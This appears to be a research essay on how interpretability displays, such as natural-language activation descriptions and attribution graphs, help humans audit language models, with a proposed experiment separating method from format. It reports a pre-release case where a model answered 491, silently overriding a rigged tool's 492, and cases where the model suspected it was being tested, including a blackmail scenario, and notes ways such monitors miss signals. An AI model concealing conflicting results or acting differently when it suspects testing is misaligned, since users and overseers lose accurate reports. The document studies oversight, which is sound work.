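Agents can also help people choose what to read. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model sort a graph's features into labelled groups. On questions like the one about Dallas, the model recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 graphs. They then used the method on 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and had another model flag the interesting ones for human review. However, a fault that looked ordinary to the flagging model would not reach the human.

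### The tool that returned 492

A case from the pre-release testing of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how prose and a graph can work together. Automated tests had found that the model sometimes ignored tool outputs. In the example Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examine, a user asks the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer is 491, but the testers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model had been told that the user couldn't see the tool's output, but that it should report results accurately. It answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

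An overseer who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong, but the user would wrongly believe that the code had produced 491. The model may have failed to process the tool's output, trusted its own calculation more, or intended to deceive the user.

The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that answer. They also mentioned deception and an incorrect result, but only at the position where the model wrote the answer. The team took this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive.

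The researchers then made an attribution graph. In it, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active at the tool's output. Both affected the answer, but the "ends in 91" features affected it more. The model had therefore taken in the tool's output but given it less weight than its own calculation, as the prose had suggested.

The graph was a useful check on the verbalizer because the two fail in different ways. A verbalizer can invent a number because it fits the story. The graph comes from a separate calculation on the model's features, so it would not repeat that error. It also shows the relative strength of the two influences, which the verbalizer's prose can't. But the graph misses whatever its features fail to capture, and it doesn't explain why the model's own answer had the stronger influence.

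A second display adds less the more often it confirms false explanations. Suppose researchers draw 100 explanations from NLA text, 40 of them true, and graphs confirm 32 of the true ones. If the graphs also confirm 6 of the 60 false ones, 84% of the confirmed explanations are true. If they confirm 30 of the false ones, the figure falls to 52%, which is not much better than the original 40%, though researchers will be more confident. This could happen if researchers who have read the text search the graphs for something that fits it. Asking a colleague who hasn't seen the text to read the graphs would reduce that risk.

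The graph also didn't test the most serious question, whether the model intended to deceive. The reassuring answer that it didn't depends on the NLA text not mentioning deception earlier, which is weak evidence because NLA descriptions often omit things the activations contain.

Comparing displays can also reveal such omissions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, these signs appeared in the NLA text for more than 5% of transcripts. They appeared that often in the model's own writing on only one evaluation, a scenario in which the model could resort to blackmail, and there the NLA text contained them for fewer transcripts than the writing did. The team had generated NLA text for only 50 random positions in responses thousands of tokens long, and even the text for positions next to an openly stated suspicion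 did not include it. An overseer who read the NLA text instead of the written reasoning would have missed some suspicions that the model stated openly.

### A comparison that would isolate format

The main limit of these audits as evidence about format is that they compare whole tools. An NLA differs from a sparse autoencoder in what it extracts, what its weights already contain and how it presents the result, and the human teams also differed in what they could access. A better experiment would give every auditor the same access and vary the method and the format separately:

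| | Shown as a table | Shown as prose |
|---|---|---|
| **Sparse autoencoder** | One feature per row, with its strength | The same features and strengths, in sentences from a fixed template |
| **NLA** | One claim per row, in the NLA's own words | The original description |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of format, and comparing the rows would show the effect of method. The experiment could also show whether prose helps with only one of the methods. The NLA table should not mark which claims are true, because that would add information.

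Half the models should be sound, and auditors should be able to report that a model has no fault. Researchers could then calculate d′ and the criterion to learn whether a format helps auditors recognise faults or only makes them more suspicious. They should also record whether auditors identified the right fault or only sensed that something was wrong.

The main obstacle is the size of the experiment. It would need about 170 independent audits of faulty models in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 35% to 50%. Repeated audits of the same model are not fully independent, so the experiment would also need many different models. That many audits would be feasible with AI agents but not with teams of experts. Researchers could use agents to find the largest differences between formats, then test whether those differences also appear with people, using shorter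 tasks and faults that the participants haven't seen.
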